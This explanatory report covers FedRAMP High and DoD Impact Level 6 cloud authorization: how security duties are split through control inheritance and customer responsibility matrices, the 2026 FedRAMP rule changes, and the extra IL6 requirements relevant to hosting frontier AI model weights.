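# FedRAMP High, DoD Impact Level 6 and the Protection of Frontier Model Weights

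## What are FedRAMP High and Impact Level 6?

FedRAMP High and Impact Level 6 are approval levels for cloud computing services that the United States government buys. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) covers clouds that handle unclassified federal data, and High is its strictest level. Impact Level 6 (IL6) is the Defense Department's level for clouds that handle classified information up to Secret. Agencies mostly buy frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day, as cloud services, so a copy of the model sits in a data centre whose security the government has assessed against one of these standards or a lower level of the same schemes.

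### Model weights

A trained AI model consists mainly of its model weights, the numbers adjusted during training until the model gave useful output. A frontier model has hundreds of billions of them or more. To answer requests, a cloud service loads the weights into the memory of specialised processors and runs each request through them. The surrounding software is small by comparison, and competent engineers can write their own. Producing the weights takes months of computing and a great deal of money, but copying them only requires moving hundreds or thousands of gigabytes.

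Anyone who copies the weights and has enough processors can run the model without the company that trained it. That company cannot turn away customers, notice misuse or switch off that copy. Further training can also remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, at a small fraction of the original training cost.

Most customers never receive the weights. They send requests to a service that the developer runs, or that a cloud host (the company whose authorized cloud stores and runs the weights) offers under an agreement with the developer. A government deployment usually adds another copy of the weights, in data centres reserved for government customers. A thief who takes that copy gets the same weights as one who breaks into the developer, and good security at the developer does nothing to prevent the theft.

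### Impact ratings, controls and baselines

Federal agencies choose security measures for a system after rating how much harm a security failure could do. They use FIPS 199, a standard that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2004. An agency separately rates the potential damage to its operations, its assets or individuals from a loss of confidentiality (outsiders read the information), integrity (someone alters it) and availability (the agency cannot access it). The rating is low if the damage would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic. The highest of the three ratings sets the level of the whole system. An ambulance dispatch system may rate high even if it contains little secret information, because people could die if it stopped.

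The rating determines which controls the system needs. A control is a numbered security requirement from NIST Special Publication 800-53. This catalogue, now in its fifth revision, sorts more than a thousand requirements into twenty families. AC-3 (access enforcement), for example, requires a system to allow only approved access. Some controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as the maximum number of consecutive failed logons in AC-7. Many also have enhancements, written in brackets after the number, such as AT-2(2), which requires staff training to cover recognising insider threats.

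A baseline is the set of controls required at a given level. NIST publishes one each for low, moderate and high impact. FedRAMP builds its own baselines for cloud services from these, adding some controls and setting many of the values that NIST leaves open. In the last version before FedRAMP's 2026 rules, the baselines had 156 controls at Low, 323 at Moderate and 410 at High, counting enhancements.

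The access control family illustrates how the baselines differ. For the lowest of its full baselines, FedRAMP (2026) lists eleven controls from this family, including AC-3 (access enforcement) but not AC-6 (least privilege), which limits each user and program to the access its task needs. NIST adds AC-6 at moderate. At high, NIST adds an enhancement that allows administrators to issue privileged commands over a network only for compelling operational reasons.

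### The authorization boundary and the assessor

Controls apply to a defined system, and the authorization boundary encloses the components that an authorization covers and an assessor tests. These include servers, storage, networks and the tools administrators use to run them. A cloud host may sell hundreds of services with only some inside the boundary, so an agency has to check that the service it wants is included. For a hosted model, an assessor examines the storage that holds the weights and the staff accounts that can open it only if they are inside the boundary. The computers on which the developer trained the model are usually outside it.

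Many services are built on other companies' clouds. If the underlying cloud is authorized, the service can rely on controls that the cloud already implements, which is called control inheritance. FedRAMP's 2026 rules use the term "Minimum Assessment Scope" for what an assessment must include. According to FedRAMP's changelog, since 2 November 2026 each service's public listing on the FedRAMP Marketplace has shown which third-party resources fall within that scope and which of those have their own certification.

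A third-party assessor (3PAO) is an accredited firm that a provider hires to test its controls for FedRAMP. Winvale, a consultancy, gives "independent assessor" as the new official term. Under the 2026 rules, a provider that applies for anything above the entry level must submit an independent assessment no more than three months old. An assessor may update an assessment up to nine months old by reviewing what has changed since. The provider must file the application itself and remains accountable for everything in it, including the parts written by the assessor or a consultant.

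### FedRAMP's approval and the agency's own

The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that sets management policy for federal agencies, established FedRAMP in a memorandum of 8 December 2011. *Modernizing the Federal Risk Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (Young, 2023) describes the program's purpose as speeding up the use of cloud services and keeping agencies from each repeating the same security review. Congress wrote the program into law in the FedRAMP Authorization Act of 2022 and placed it in the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing.

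An agency that wants to use a cloud service must issue its own authorization to operate (ATO), in which a senior official formally accepts the risk of running a system on that service. FedRAMP gives agencies a shared, standard package of evidence for that decision. In explanatory text for its 2026 rules, published as a preview in May, FedRAMP stated that it does not grant any ATO or accept risk on behalf of any agency.

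For years, "authorization" referred to both steps, so a vendor's claim to be "FedRAMP authorized" could sound like permission to operate anywhere in government. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that the 2026 rules call FedRAMP's part "certification" to avoid this confusion.

On the traditional route, a provider first finds an agency willing to sponsor it. That agency reviews the service, signs an ATO letter and sends it to FedRAMP, which checks the package for completeness and certifies the service. From then on the sponsor is one customer among others, and each further agency can reuse the package to reach its own ATO. The preview text of FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026) forbids agencies to place extra security requirements on a certified service unless the agency's head, or a delegate, finds a demonstrable need.

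### The Defense Department's Impact Levels

The Defense Department starts from FedRAMP's baselines and adds its own requirements as the information becomes more sensitive. The Defense Information Systems Agency grants a cloud host a provisional authorization at a given impact level. The mission owner, the defence program that uses the cloud, then needs an authorization for the system it builds there. The department once had six levels but merged two of them into their neighbours, so the numbering has gaps.

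| Impact Level | Data it admits |
|---|---|
| IL2 | Information cleared for public release, and other unclassified information of low sensitivity |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, which law or policy requires agencies to protect although it is not secret: health and personnel records, for example, or export-controlled technical data |
| IL5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs stronger protection, and unclassified information in national security systems |
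| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret |

The highest of the four DoD impact levels, IL6, covers information only up to Secret. It does not cover Top Secret material or compartmented intelligence, which even people with a clearance need special access to see. The government authorizes clouds for both under separate rules. FedRAMP High does not allow any classified information, so a Secret workload needs IL6, which adds requirements for classified systems to the FedRAMP controls.

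### Classes A to D and the 20x route

FedRAMP also used to call Low, Moderate and High "impact levels", which were easy to confuse with the Defense Department's numbered levels. On 4 May 2026 it relabelled every listing on its Marketplace with a class from A to D. Classes B, C and D correspond to Low, Moderate and High in FedRAMP's table of designations, so FedRAMP High is now Class D. Class A replaces "FedRAMP Ready", which described providers that looked prepared for a full assessment. FedRAMP says a class indicates how much information a provider supplies about its service, not how secure the service is.

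The table below shows the classes alongside the progress of "20x", the faster route to certification that FedRAMP opened in 2026. Will (2026) reported the counts on 3 November in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*.

| Class | Earlier name | Intended use | 20x certifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | FedRAMP Ready | First entry to the federal market | 7 |
| B | Low | Small-scale or light use | 12 from the pilot, none in full |
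| C | Moderate | Services in use across a whole agency | About 14 from the pilot, 1 in full |
| D | High | Systems whose failure could cripple an agency or cost lives | None |

The older route is now called Rev5, after the fifth revision of SP 800-53. A Rev5 provider documents how it implements each control in the baseline, and FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026) describes packages that could run to thousands of pages. Under 20x, the provider instead reports on a shorter set of "key security indicators", such as how it restricts network traffic or logs changes, and applies directly to FedRAMP without a sponsor.

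Much of the evidence is meant to come from software that continually checks the service. For Class C, the rules require at least two automated checks for each indicator and six months of historical results. For Class D, they require at least four checks and eighteen months of results, requirements that FedRAMP set before certifying any service at that level. A new service may start without the full history if it has the means to collect it. The assessor's task also changes. According to FedRAMP's *Phase 2 Pilot Assessment*, assessors in the pilot were to analyse and validate the material that the provider presented and attest to its quality.

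FedRAMP reviews on the older route have also become faster. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, said the average review time had dropped from a year to under 30 days by the end of fiscal year 2025, according to Federal News Network's *FedRAMP putting final pieces in place for major modernization effort* (2026). He credited moving staff to final assessments, which cleared a backlog of more than 100 services.

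AI companies are prominent among the early users of 20x. The first full Class C certification went to Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine. OpenAI's ChatGPT holds a Class C certification from the pilot, Google's Gemini for Government holds one at Class B, and some Anthropic products have entered the process. All of these are below High. The 2026 rules restrict 20x to services that run on infrastructure FedRAMP has already certified, and they exclude Class D. A cloud host that operates its own data centres, as the largest ones do, cannot use 20x even at the lower classes.

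The old and new rules overlap at the end of 2026. FedRAMP released its Consolidated Rules for 2026 on 24 June, and they already govern new 20x certifications, which opened on 3 August for Class A and on 31 August for Classes B and C. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) sets 1 January 2027 as the date the rules become mandatory for everyone. Providers that already hold a certification then have until the start of their next independent assessment to comply.

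FedRAMP (2026) brought forward one part, its rules on finding and fixing vulnerabilities, after the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued a directive on software flaws in June. These rules have applied to every certified service since 7 December 2026. Providers that need longer can keep their certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective action plan.

Existing FedRAMP High authorizations continue as Rev5 Class D certifications, and a new one still requires an agency sponsor, an independent assessment and the Rev5 controls.

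The replacement is late. In September 2026, FedRAMP's *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D* proposed a pilot for at most ten providers, with applications in the first week of December. It predicted that the result would give more assurance than Rev5 Class D. Lazarus Alliance's *FedRAMP 20x Phase 4 Is Open* (2026), a consultancy's page that cites a FedRAMP notice of 16 November, reports that the pilot will start in January 2027 and that this phase will end no earlier than June.

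FedRAMP will take no applications for new Rev5 certifications after 11 June 2027. Its announcement makes no exception for Class D, although as of the May preview, Rev5 was expected to stay open for such services. Unless FedRAMP finishes the 20x requirements for Class D by then or moves the deadline, a provider that has not yet applied for High will have no way to do so for a time.

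## How does control inheritance divide security duties?

Every service that holds FedRAMP High came through the Rev5 route, which requires the provider to account in writing for each control in the baseline but not to carry out every control itself. A company that rents its servers from a larger cloud relies on that cloud to guard the data centre, and the agency decides which of its own employees should have accounts. The provider records this split in a system security plan and in a customer responsibility matrix (CRM) drawn from it. The agency uses both to write its own plan, which goes to the official who signs the authorization to operate.

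### The provider's security plan

FedRAMP (2023) supplies the template for the High controls and last revised it in September 2024. The template has a table for each control, where the provider enters the job role best able to answer questions about it, any values that NIST left open, and whether the control is in place or only planned. The provider also describes how the control works and ticks a box for its origin, meaning whose systems or staff carry it out. FedRAMP defines seven origins.

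| Origin | Who does the work | FedRAMP's example |
|---|---|---|
| Service provider corporate | The provider, through its company-wide network | The corporate network translates internet names into addresses for the service |
| Service provider system specific | The provider, within this one service | Intrusion detection that runs on the service's servers but not on the corporate network |
| Service provider hybrid | The provider, partly company-wide and partly within the service | Scans of the corporate network, plus scans of the service's own databases |
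| Configured by customer | The customer, by changing a setting | The agency enters its own range of network addresses |
| Provided by customer | The customer, by adding hardware or software | The agency supplies the login system for two-factor authentication |
| Shared | The provider and the customer, each in part | Both run security training |
| Inherited | Another provider whose service already has a FedRAMP authorization | A software service relies on the physical security of an infrastructure cloud |

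The provider fully implements corporate, system-specific and hybrid controls. The distinction among the three mainly helps the assessor know whether to look for evidence in the company's general IT department or in the service itself. A control "configured by customer" is incomplete until the agency changes a setting, and one "provided by customer" requires a product that the agency supplies.

One control can have several origins. On the form for AC-2 (account management), FedRAMP lets the provider tick every box that applies, because the provider may manage its own staff's accounts while customers manage their own.

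### What a provider can inherit, and who tests it

A provider can claim inheritance only from a service that FedRAMP has authorized ("certified" in the 2026 rules). If an application vendor sends its security alerts through an outside company without that status, the vendor is fully responsible for the controls involved.

Each family in the NIST catalogue opens with a policy control, such as AC-1 for access control or PE-1 for physical protection, which requires written policies and procedures. FedRAMP's older template, for the previous revision of the catalogue, did not let providers inherit these "-1" controls. The current template is slightly less strict, but a provider still cannot inherit them completely and must describe its own role, which may be minimal. A vendor without a data centre therefore has to write something about physical protection, even if it only names the cloud it relies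 on and the employee who checks that cloud's status.

FedRAMP's template is inconsistent about how much a provider should write for the controls it inherits. Under one instruction, the provider should state what functionality comes from the other provider. Under another, providers of software and platform services built on an infrastructure cloud should write only "Inherited" and let FedRAMP's reviewers judge whether that is appropriate. A reader of a one-word entry cannot tell which parts of the control the underlying cloud covers.

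The provider's assessor tests the controls that the provider carries out, including its part of the shared ones. If the provider offers a control for customers to inherit, the assessor also checks that they can inherit it. Customers can inherit some controls only in certain circumstances, which the provider must describe. For example, under version 3.7 of the matrix for Esri's online mapping service, an agency had to display a notice before visitors could reach its public maps, but it could inherit that requirement if it published none.

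FedRAMP makes customer agencies responsible for implementing, documenting and testing the controls assigned to them, and a provider has no duty to have that work tested.

The assessor does not test the underlying cloud either. FedRAMP (2017) explained the method in guidance on annual assessments, written for the previous revision of the catalogue. The vendor's plan describes what the cloud supplies, and the cloud's own plan describes how. The vendor's assessor checks that the vendor uses the cloud as the plan describes, and assumes that the cloud complies because it holds an authorization. If the cloud supplies audit logs, the assessor collects evidence only from the vendor that the logs arrive. This avoids much repeated work, since hundreds of services may run on the same cloud, but a mistake in the cloud's assessment carries over into the assessment of every service that runs on it.

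### From the matrix to the agency's authorization

The provider summarizes its security plan in a workbook, which FedRAMP places in Appendix J of that plan. The workbook contains the control implementation summary, which lists every control and who owns it, and the CRM, which sets out what the customer must do. In its review checklist for agency authorizations, FedRAMP has reviewers confirm that the customer's duties are clear in both the workbook and the plan's entries for individual controls.

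The *Cloud.gov FedRAMP Moderate Authorization Process* describes the next steps for the agency. Cloud.gov is a platform the General Services Administration runs for other agencies to host applications on. The agency first requests the security package, which usually takes three to five business days. The package contains the provider's plan, the workbook, the assessor's report and a list of known weaknesses with the provider's plans for fixing them.

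The agency then writes a security plan for its own system and marks each control as inherited, shared or customer-owned. It refers to Cloud.gov's summary for inherited controls and documents its own part of shared controls. For customer-owned controls, it does all the work and gathers the evidence. An assessor tests the shared and customer-owned controls, and the agency sends the results to its authorizing official. Cloud.gov estimates that most agencies finish within 6 to 12 weeks. In later years the agency retests only the shared and customer-owned controls, because Cloud.gov monitors the rest.

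The official's signature covers the whole system, including the inherited parts that the agency has never tested. The agency must also set the impact level of its own system, regardless of the provider's class. In the Defense Department, the mission owner has a similar role but works under additional rules.

### A worked example

Suppose an agency keeps permit records in an application that a vendor sells as a software service. The vendor rents its servers and storage from an infrastructure cloud. Both services are authorized at FedRAMP High, and that baseline includes the four controls below.

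| Control | Infrastructure cloud | Application vendor | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| PE-3 (physical access control) | Guards and locks the data centres | Inherits from the cloud | Inherits for the data centres, and secures its own offices |
| AC-2 (account management) | Manages its engineers' accounts | Manages its staff's accounts in the application and at the cloud | Decides who may use the application, and removes people who leave |
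| SC-28 (protection of information at rest) | Offers encrypted storage | Turns encryption on and controls access to the keys | Protects any copies it exports |
| IR-6 (incident reporting) | Reports incidents in its service | Reports incidents in the application | Reports to its own security staff and to federal authorities |

PE-3, the control for physical access, is the simplest case. The vendor marks it "Inherited" and names the cloud provider. The vendor's assessor never visits the data centre, because the provider's assessor has already examined the gates, badges and visitor records. The agency inherits the control through the vendor, usually without a contract with the cloud provider. The inherited control does not cover a clerk's laptop that holds a downloaded permit file.

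Each layer must carry out AC-2 (account management) itself, because each has its own accounts. The vendor manages its staff's accounts in the application and the accounts its engineers use to control the rented servers. For those servers, the vendor is the customer in the cloud provider's responsibility matrix. The application can provide a way to disable accounts and can log out idle users, but the agency has to act when one of its employees resigns, because the vendor does not know about the resignation.

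To make this part of the job easier, FedRAMP's *Secure Configuration Guide* (2026) requires every certified provider above the entry class to publish or otherwise supply instructions for its most powerful administrator accounts, including how to set them up securely and how to shut them down. An earlier version of the rule, in the *Recommended Secure Configuration* (2025), described this guidance as a supplement to the CRM. FedRAMP's rules for agencies cover secure configuration review, so reviewing the guidance is the agency's task.

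SC-28 is easier to get wrong because infrastructure clouds commonly let customers choose how to encrypt their storage and who holds the keys. If a vendor marks SC-28 as inherited because the cloud offers encryption, but leaves an optional setting off, the plan looks complete while anyone with access to the disks can read the vendor's records. An accurate entry would assign the encryption mechanism to the cloud and the choice of settings to the vendor. Even with the right settings, the storage system decrypts records for any account with permission to read them, so protecting stored data depends heavily on how well the vendor and the agency manage accounts under AC-2.

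The agency also has more to check than before. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, the program now expects providers to use encryption that meets the federal standard, FIPS 140, only for sensitive data, and it no longer assumes that all federal customer data is sensitive. Providers document where they use this encryption, and the agency has to find out whether it covers the agency's permit records and whether those records need it.

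For IR-6, the timing of reports and the definition of a reportable incident matter most. FedRAMP (2026) defines a reportable incident as one that affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. Certified providers send an initial report to FedRAMP and their agency customers, and a final one after recovery. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, providers no longer have to report incidents that involve only a "potential" loss. An agency may therefore never receive a report of an intruder whom the provider catches well before they reach any federal data, or of an outage that leaves the data intact.

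If the cloud suffers a reportable breach, the agency may depend on the vendor for the details, since the vendor is the cloud's direct customer and knows which records were on which storage. The High baseline includes an enhancement, IR-6(3), on passing incident information along the supply chain. A delay at any company earlier in that chain can delay the agency's own report. A hosted AI model adds the developer to the chain.

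### Counts from two published matrices

Of the 323 controls in the Moderate baseline, Cloud.gov lists about 155 as fully inherited from the platform and another 98 as shared, which leaves about 70 for the customer. A typical agency system on Cloud.gov would have some work to do on about 168 controls, slightly more than half. These figures are for Moderate, and Cloud.gov does not accept systems that need High.

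Cloud.gov's own summary does not match those counts, because it states that agencies can "inherit or share" about 60 percent of the controls, whereas 155 and 98 together make up 78 percent. If the 60 percent is right, customers are solely responsible for about 130 controls. Another page of the documentation, *Cloud.gov Compliance & Controls*, gives "over 60%" for inheritance and does not mention sharing. An agency planning its budget would need to count the rows of the workbook.

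Esri's matrix for ArcGIS Online, a finished mapping application, shows how much less a customer has to do at the software layer. Version 3.8, also for the Moderate baseline, has 67 rows covering 38 of the 323 controls, since many rows address only one part of a control. Four rows list the requirement only as one the customer can inherit, and almost all the others assign the customer some work.

The number of rows is a poor guide to the amount of work. Nine rows repeat the same sentence about training users. Another 24, more than a third of the total, concern how users and devices prove their identity, and an agency could satisfy many of them by connecting a well-run login system. But a single row requires the agency to determine whether the risk to the agency is acceptable.

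The matrix has no row for any of the four controls in the permit example. The absence of PE-3 is unsurprising, because customers have no part in guarding the data centres. The absence of AC-2 is harder to explain, because Esri's customers do manage their users' accounts. That duty is covered in other rows. Customers are responsible for access and roles under AC-3 (access enforcement), and for setting up and managing users under IA-5 (authenticator management). An agency that searched the matrix only for AC-2 could conclude that Esri handles accounts entirely. Similarly, the nearest row to IR-6 is IR-4 (incident handling), under which agencies are responsible for subscribing to Esri's information feeds to learn of incidents that might affect them.

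### How a duty gets lost

Calling a control "shared" means only that the provider and the customer both have duties under it. FedRAMP requires the provider to specify each side's responsibilities in the system security plan, and the division works only if that text is precise.

A vendor and an agency can both pass assessment on AU-6, the review of audit logs, even though nobody reads the logs. Suppose the permit vendor marks the control as shared, meaning that it collects the logs and the agency reads them. The agency instead assumes that the vendor looks for suspicious activity and that the agency need only respond to alerts. The vendor's assessor finds that the logs arrive and that the vendor does what its plan describes, and the agency's assessor finds staff ready to respond to alerts.

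Mistakes of this kind occur in real matrices. In *Update to our Customer Responsibility Matrix (CRM)* (2021), Cloud.gov announced corrections to its workbook, which had labelled three controls as partly inherited when customers could not inherit them: logging users out after inactivity, penetration testing, and identifying users for local access. A team that relied on the earlier version could have assumed that Cloud.gov's own penetration tests covered part of the team's application. Several other corrections increased the amount of inheritance, and Cloud.gov did not report that any of the errors had left a system exposed.

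A provider may also publish the full matrix after a service is authorized. When Cloud.gov announced the *Release of Cloud.gov Pages Customer Responsibility Matrix (CRM)*, its website publishing service had just received a FedRAMP Moderate authorization, but the matrix covered only the Low controls. Cloud.gov promised the Moderate version "in the near future", and until then customers with Moderate systems had no matrix from Cloud.gov for the additional controls. The separate release also shows that a matrix applies to one service, not everything a provider sells.

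A security duty can also go undone because neither of two providers covers it. FedRAMP's 2017 guidance called this a "gap" in implementation between a service and the cloud beneath it. Its example was a software service that had moved to a new revision of the control catalogue while its infrastructure cloud was still on the old one. The assessor had to report the known gap, and the software provider had to check with the cloud provider at least every 30 days until the gap closed. This procedure works for gaps that someone has noticed. An assessor who tests only one provider's part will notice a gap mainly by comparing the two providers' descriptions of the control, which is difficult if one description is only the word "Inherited".

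If an agency wrongly marks a control as inherited, its own assessment is the last chance to catch the error before the system goes live. But its assessor has no reason to test a control marked as inherited, and under Cloud.gov's model the agency does not retest inherited controls in later years.

### The security decision record

FedRAMP is retiring the system security plan, the document on which this division is based. It now lists the plan's template as "legacy", and under the 2026 rules a provider writes a security decision record instead. FedRAMP reasons that an agency does not implement the provider's plan, but needs an account of the provider's decisions to assess the risk.

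FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) requires providers seeking a new Rev5 certification to have the record from 1 January 2027. Existing holders have until 1 August 2027, plus a grace period that ends when they start their first independent assessment after that date. Since assessments are annual, some High services could keep the old plan and workbook until the middle of 2028.

For each Rev5 control, the provider must briefly summarize the measures that address it, "including inheritance from another cloud service offering if applicable", and how the provider checks that they work. The same entry includes an independent assessor's verification. FedRAMP's list of contents for the record includes neither the seven origins nor a customer matrix. The Secure Configuration Guide covers part of the customer's side, but its mandatory content concerns only the most powerful administrator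 accounts, so the guide would not settle who reads the audit logs.

Inheritance will also become less uniform. FedRAMP has removed most of the values it used to set within the NIST controls and expects providers to choose their own. Two certified clouds can therefore both offer AC-7, the limit on failed logons, but allow different numbers of attempts. The provider has to state its value in the record, and an agency with a stricter policy has to compare that value with its own before it marks the control as inherited.

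## What does Impact Level 6 add, and what is left to the mission owner?

The Defense Department avoids part of this problem by setting many of the values itself. For AC-7, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) requires a cloud service to lock an administrator's account after three failed logons, or after five if the administrator signs in with a hardware token for the Secret network. The account stays locked until an administrator releases it. A provider that wants an authorization above IL2 has to use those numbers, whatever it chose for FedRAMP.

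DISA has split its single cloud security guide in two. The *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) sets out what a cloud host must do to earn an authorization, and the *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide Overview* (2025) covers the mission owner's duties. Both are dated 30 January 2025, and they are inconsistent in a few places.

### How the control set is built

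IL6 starts from FedRAMP High and adds three layers, because any system that holds classified information is a national security system. This legal category also includes systems used for intelligence, military command and weapons. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), an interagency body, selects the controls for these systems in its Instruction 1253, *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022).

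CNSSI 1253 keeps the three impact ratings separate instead of using the highest one for the whole system. DISA writes the IL6 rating as "HHx", meaning high confidentiality, high integrity and no fixed level of availability. Assessors check availability only against the FedRAMP baseline, so a mission owner that needs more has to put it in the contract.

| Layer | What it contributes at IL6 | Size |
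|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP High | The baseline for unclassified federal data | 410 controls before the 2026 rules |
| FedRAMP+ | The Department's own additions and changed values | 26 entries, plus one for systems that pass data between networks of different classification |
| CNSSI 1253 | The selection for high confidentiality and integrity, including controls marked for national security systems | No count from DISA |
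| Classified information overlay | Further controls and changed values for classified systems | No count from DISA |

DISA gives no total for the full set of controls, and adding up the layers would not produce one. Some of the 26 FedRAMP+ entries are new controls, but others, such as AC-7, set new values for controls already in FedRAMP High. DISA also warns that the list is incomplete. Some kinds of data, such as personal records, require additional overlays.

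When the layers set different values for the same control, the classified overlay prevails. For example, if the overlay set its own limit for AC-7, that limit would replace DISA's. If the overlay sets no value, the value in DISA's guide applies. If DISA gives none, the Department's standard value applies, and CNSSI 1253 fills any remaining gap. The official who authorizes the system can also tailor a value.

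DISA expects the provider to meet some of the overlay's controls and the mission owner to meet the rest, so the responsibility matrix for each service has to show who is responsible for each control.

### Controls that FedRAMP High lacks

AC-3(2), dual authorization, requires two people to approve an action before the system carries it out. The organisation decides which actions need this. If it applied the control to bulk exports, for example, an administrator acting alone could not copy a protected file out of storage.

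Neither DISA guide includes AC-3(2), dual authorization, in its list of added controls. IL6 may still require it, because DISA leaves the rest of the selection to CNSSI 1253 and the classified overlay, and any claim that it does would have to rest on those documents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Authorizing Official Program Guidance Documents* lists the overlay as Attachment 5 in the 1253 series. A mission owner can also ask for dual authorization directly, since DISA lets mission owners write any control from the NIST catalogue into their contracts.

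DISA does confirm the controls in the next table for IL6, and none of them is in the FedRAMP High baseline.

| Control | What it requires | Where DISA applies it |
|---|---|---|
| MA-5(2) | Staff who maintain a classified system hold clearances for the information on it | IL6 |
| MA-5(3) | Staff who maintain a classified system are US citizens | IL6 |
| MA-5(4) | Cleared foreign nationals maintain a classified system only if an allied government owns it or shares ownership | IL6 |
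| PS-3(4) | Users and administrators meet citizenship rules | IL4 to IL6 |
| SA-9(6) | The customer alone controls the encryption keys for data it places with a provider | IL4 to IL6 |
| SA-9(7) | The customer can check that nobody has altered its data while a provider holds it | IL4 to IL6 |
| SA-9(8) | Data stays where US law applies | IL4 to IL6 |
| SC-12(6) | The customer keeps physical control of the keys when a provider encrypts its stored data | IL4 to IL6 |
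| SC-18(3) | Systems block the download of code types that the Department considers unacceptable | IL5 and IL6 |

Only the first three are specific to IL6, and they all concern who may maintain a classified system. A cloud host with an IL5 authorization already meets the others. DISA's minimum control set for an IL5 cloud that holds unclassified national security systems is the same as for IL6, except that IL6 adds the classified overlay. Much of the practical difference between the two levels therefore comes from the rules on buildings, networks and staff.

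The mission owner guide also lists thirteen controls for IL6 contracts. They include AC-16, which attaches security labels to information; IA-3(1), which makes devices prove their identity to each other cryptographically; and SC-7(14), which guards against unauthorized physical connections. DISA describes these as baseline requirements for national security systems, but says it does not currently assess all of them before authorizing a cloud service. A mission owner therefore cannot take the provider's authorization as proof that the controls are in place, and has to negotiate them and check compliance itself.

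### Separate infrastructure on the Secret network

An IL6 service must run on dedicated infrastructure in a facility approved for classified work. Federal agencies may share the hardware as long as software keeps their systems apart, but any other customer needs physically separate equipment. DISA expects the IL6 service to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial cloud. The isolation keeps outsiders away from the copy, but a flaw in the commercial software is likely to exist in the Secret version too.

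IL6 restricts the management network, which the provider's engineers use to run the service, much more than the lower levels do. At IL4 and IL5, this network may extend worldwide and may connect to the provider's corporate offices and through them to the internet, but the provider has to show that no path leads from the internet into the Department's network. At IL6, processing, storage and management must all stay inside closed Secret enclaves, so a model offered at this level has to run from a copy of its weights inside one.

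Users reach the service over SIPRNet, the Department's network for Secret information, or over another approved private circuit. An internal cloud access point, a set of devices that includes a firewall and intrusion detection, sits between SIPRNet and the cloud. It rejects any connection that starts on the cloud side unless someone has specifically approved it. DISA notes that an access point protects the Department's network from the cloud but does not protect the application running there. Protecting the application remains the job of the provider or the mission owner, depending on the type of service. The provider's administrators sign in with SIPRNet hardware tokens.

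### Cleared staff and buildings

At IL2, where DISA accepts a FedRAMP authorization as it stands, foreign nationals may work on the systems. At IL6, everyone at the provider with access to the systems or information must be a US citizen. The minimum background check is a Tier 3 investigation, which supports a Secret clearance. Staff whose mistakes or misconduct could do damage across the government need the more thorough Tier 5. If the provider grants administrator rights only for short periods, the supervising administrator needs Tier 5 and the person doing the work needs Tier 3. Cleaners and building engineers must pass a Tier 3 investigation or have an escort. The provider must have at least five people with Tier 5 investigations for higher-level meetings with the government.

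The two guides conflict on citizenship. The mission owner guide tells programs to write IL4, IL5 and IL6 contracts that allow staff to be citizens, US nationals or "U.S. persons", a term that includes permanent residents. For IL6, this is looser than the provider guide's rule. The clearance requirement would still exclude most non-citizens, because the government normally grants clearances only to citizens.

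For a commercial data centre, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) must also clear the facility and the provider's top management. DCSA can begin only once the provider has a contract that involves classified work. But defence procurement rules generally require a cloud provider to have its authorization before it wins a contract, and DISA acknowledges that a provider without an existing IL6 service or a cleared facility cannot meet that condition. The rules allow the Department's chief information officer to waive the requirement, or the provider to run a private service from a US government facility and obtain its authorization before the service goes into use. An application vendor that has never held a classified contract therefore has good reason to build on a cloud that is already authorized.

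### Penetration tests

The Department has the right to attack IL6 services to test them. FedRAMP also requires penetration tests, but the provider hires the tester. Under the provider guide, the Department may test from inside and outside the service at any time, with methods it has approved and "in coordination with the CSP". Under the mission owner guide, the mission owner is to secure a contract that lets the Department choose both the time and the methods, with no requirement to coordinate with the provider. The contract is the place to settle whether the Department may run surprise tests, which measure whether the provider's staff notice an intruder. DISA sets no minimum number of tests, so the Department may never have used this right on a given service.

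### What the provisional authorization covers

To apply for IL6, a provider needs a sponsor within the Department, such as a military service or agency. For a service in a commercial facility, a FedRAMP-accredited assessor tests the controls, and DISA and DCSA jointly review the assessor's report. DISA's authorizing official then decides whether to grant the provisional authorization. For a cloud inside a defence data centre, the Department's own assessors test the controls.

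The provisional authorization covers a single service. An application vendor that builds on an authorized IL6 cloud inherits that cloud's compliance and any failures to comply, but still needs a provisional authorization for its own application. If the vendor relies on a second service that lacks a provisional authorization, DISA assesses that service as part of the vendor's, but that does not authorize the second service separately. The vendor is contractually responsible for every provider beneath it and may lose its authorization if one of those providers loses its own.

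To keep the authorization, the provider undergoes an annual assessment and gives the Department 30 days' notice of significant changes. A planned change of ownership requires six months' notice, so that mission owners have time to move their data elsewhere. DISA can revoke the authorization if the provider makes an unapproved change that affects risk, but it calls revocation an extreme measure and says it would first work with the provider to fix the problem.

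DISA describes the provisional authorization as a "provisional or partial risk acceptance". It goes further than FedRAMP, which accepts no risk on an agency's behalf, but it cannot cover the risk from how a particular program will use the service.

### What the mission owner decides

The mission owner rates its information and picks an authorized service at the matching impact level. It then takes its system through the Risk Management Framework, the Department's procedure for approving systems. The authorizing official of its military service or agency, not DISA, signs the authorization to operate. That official reviews the evidence behind the provisional authorization and can ask for extra safeguards if an inherited risk is too high. The mission owner must then write those safeguards into the contract.

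How much the mission owner has to secure depends on the type of service.

| Type of service | Secured by the provider | Secured by the mission owner |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure (rented servers and storage) | Buildings, hardware, physical networks and the software that divides servers into virtual machines | Operating systems, applications and virtual networks |
| Platform (a ready environment for building applications) | The above, and usually the operating systems | Its own applications, and any part of the platform it manages |
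| Software (a finished application) | The whole application and everything beneath it | Its data, its user accounts and the settings it can change |

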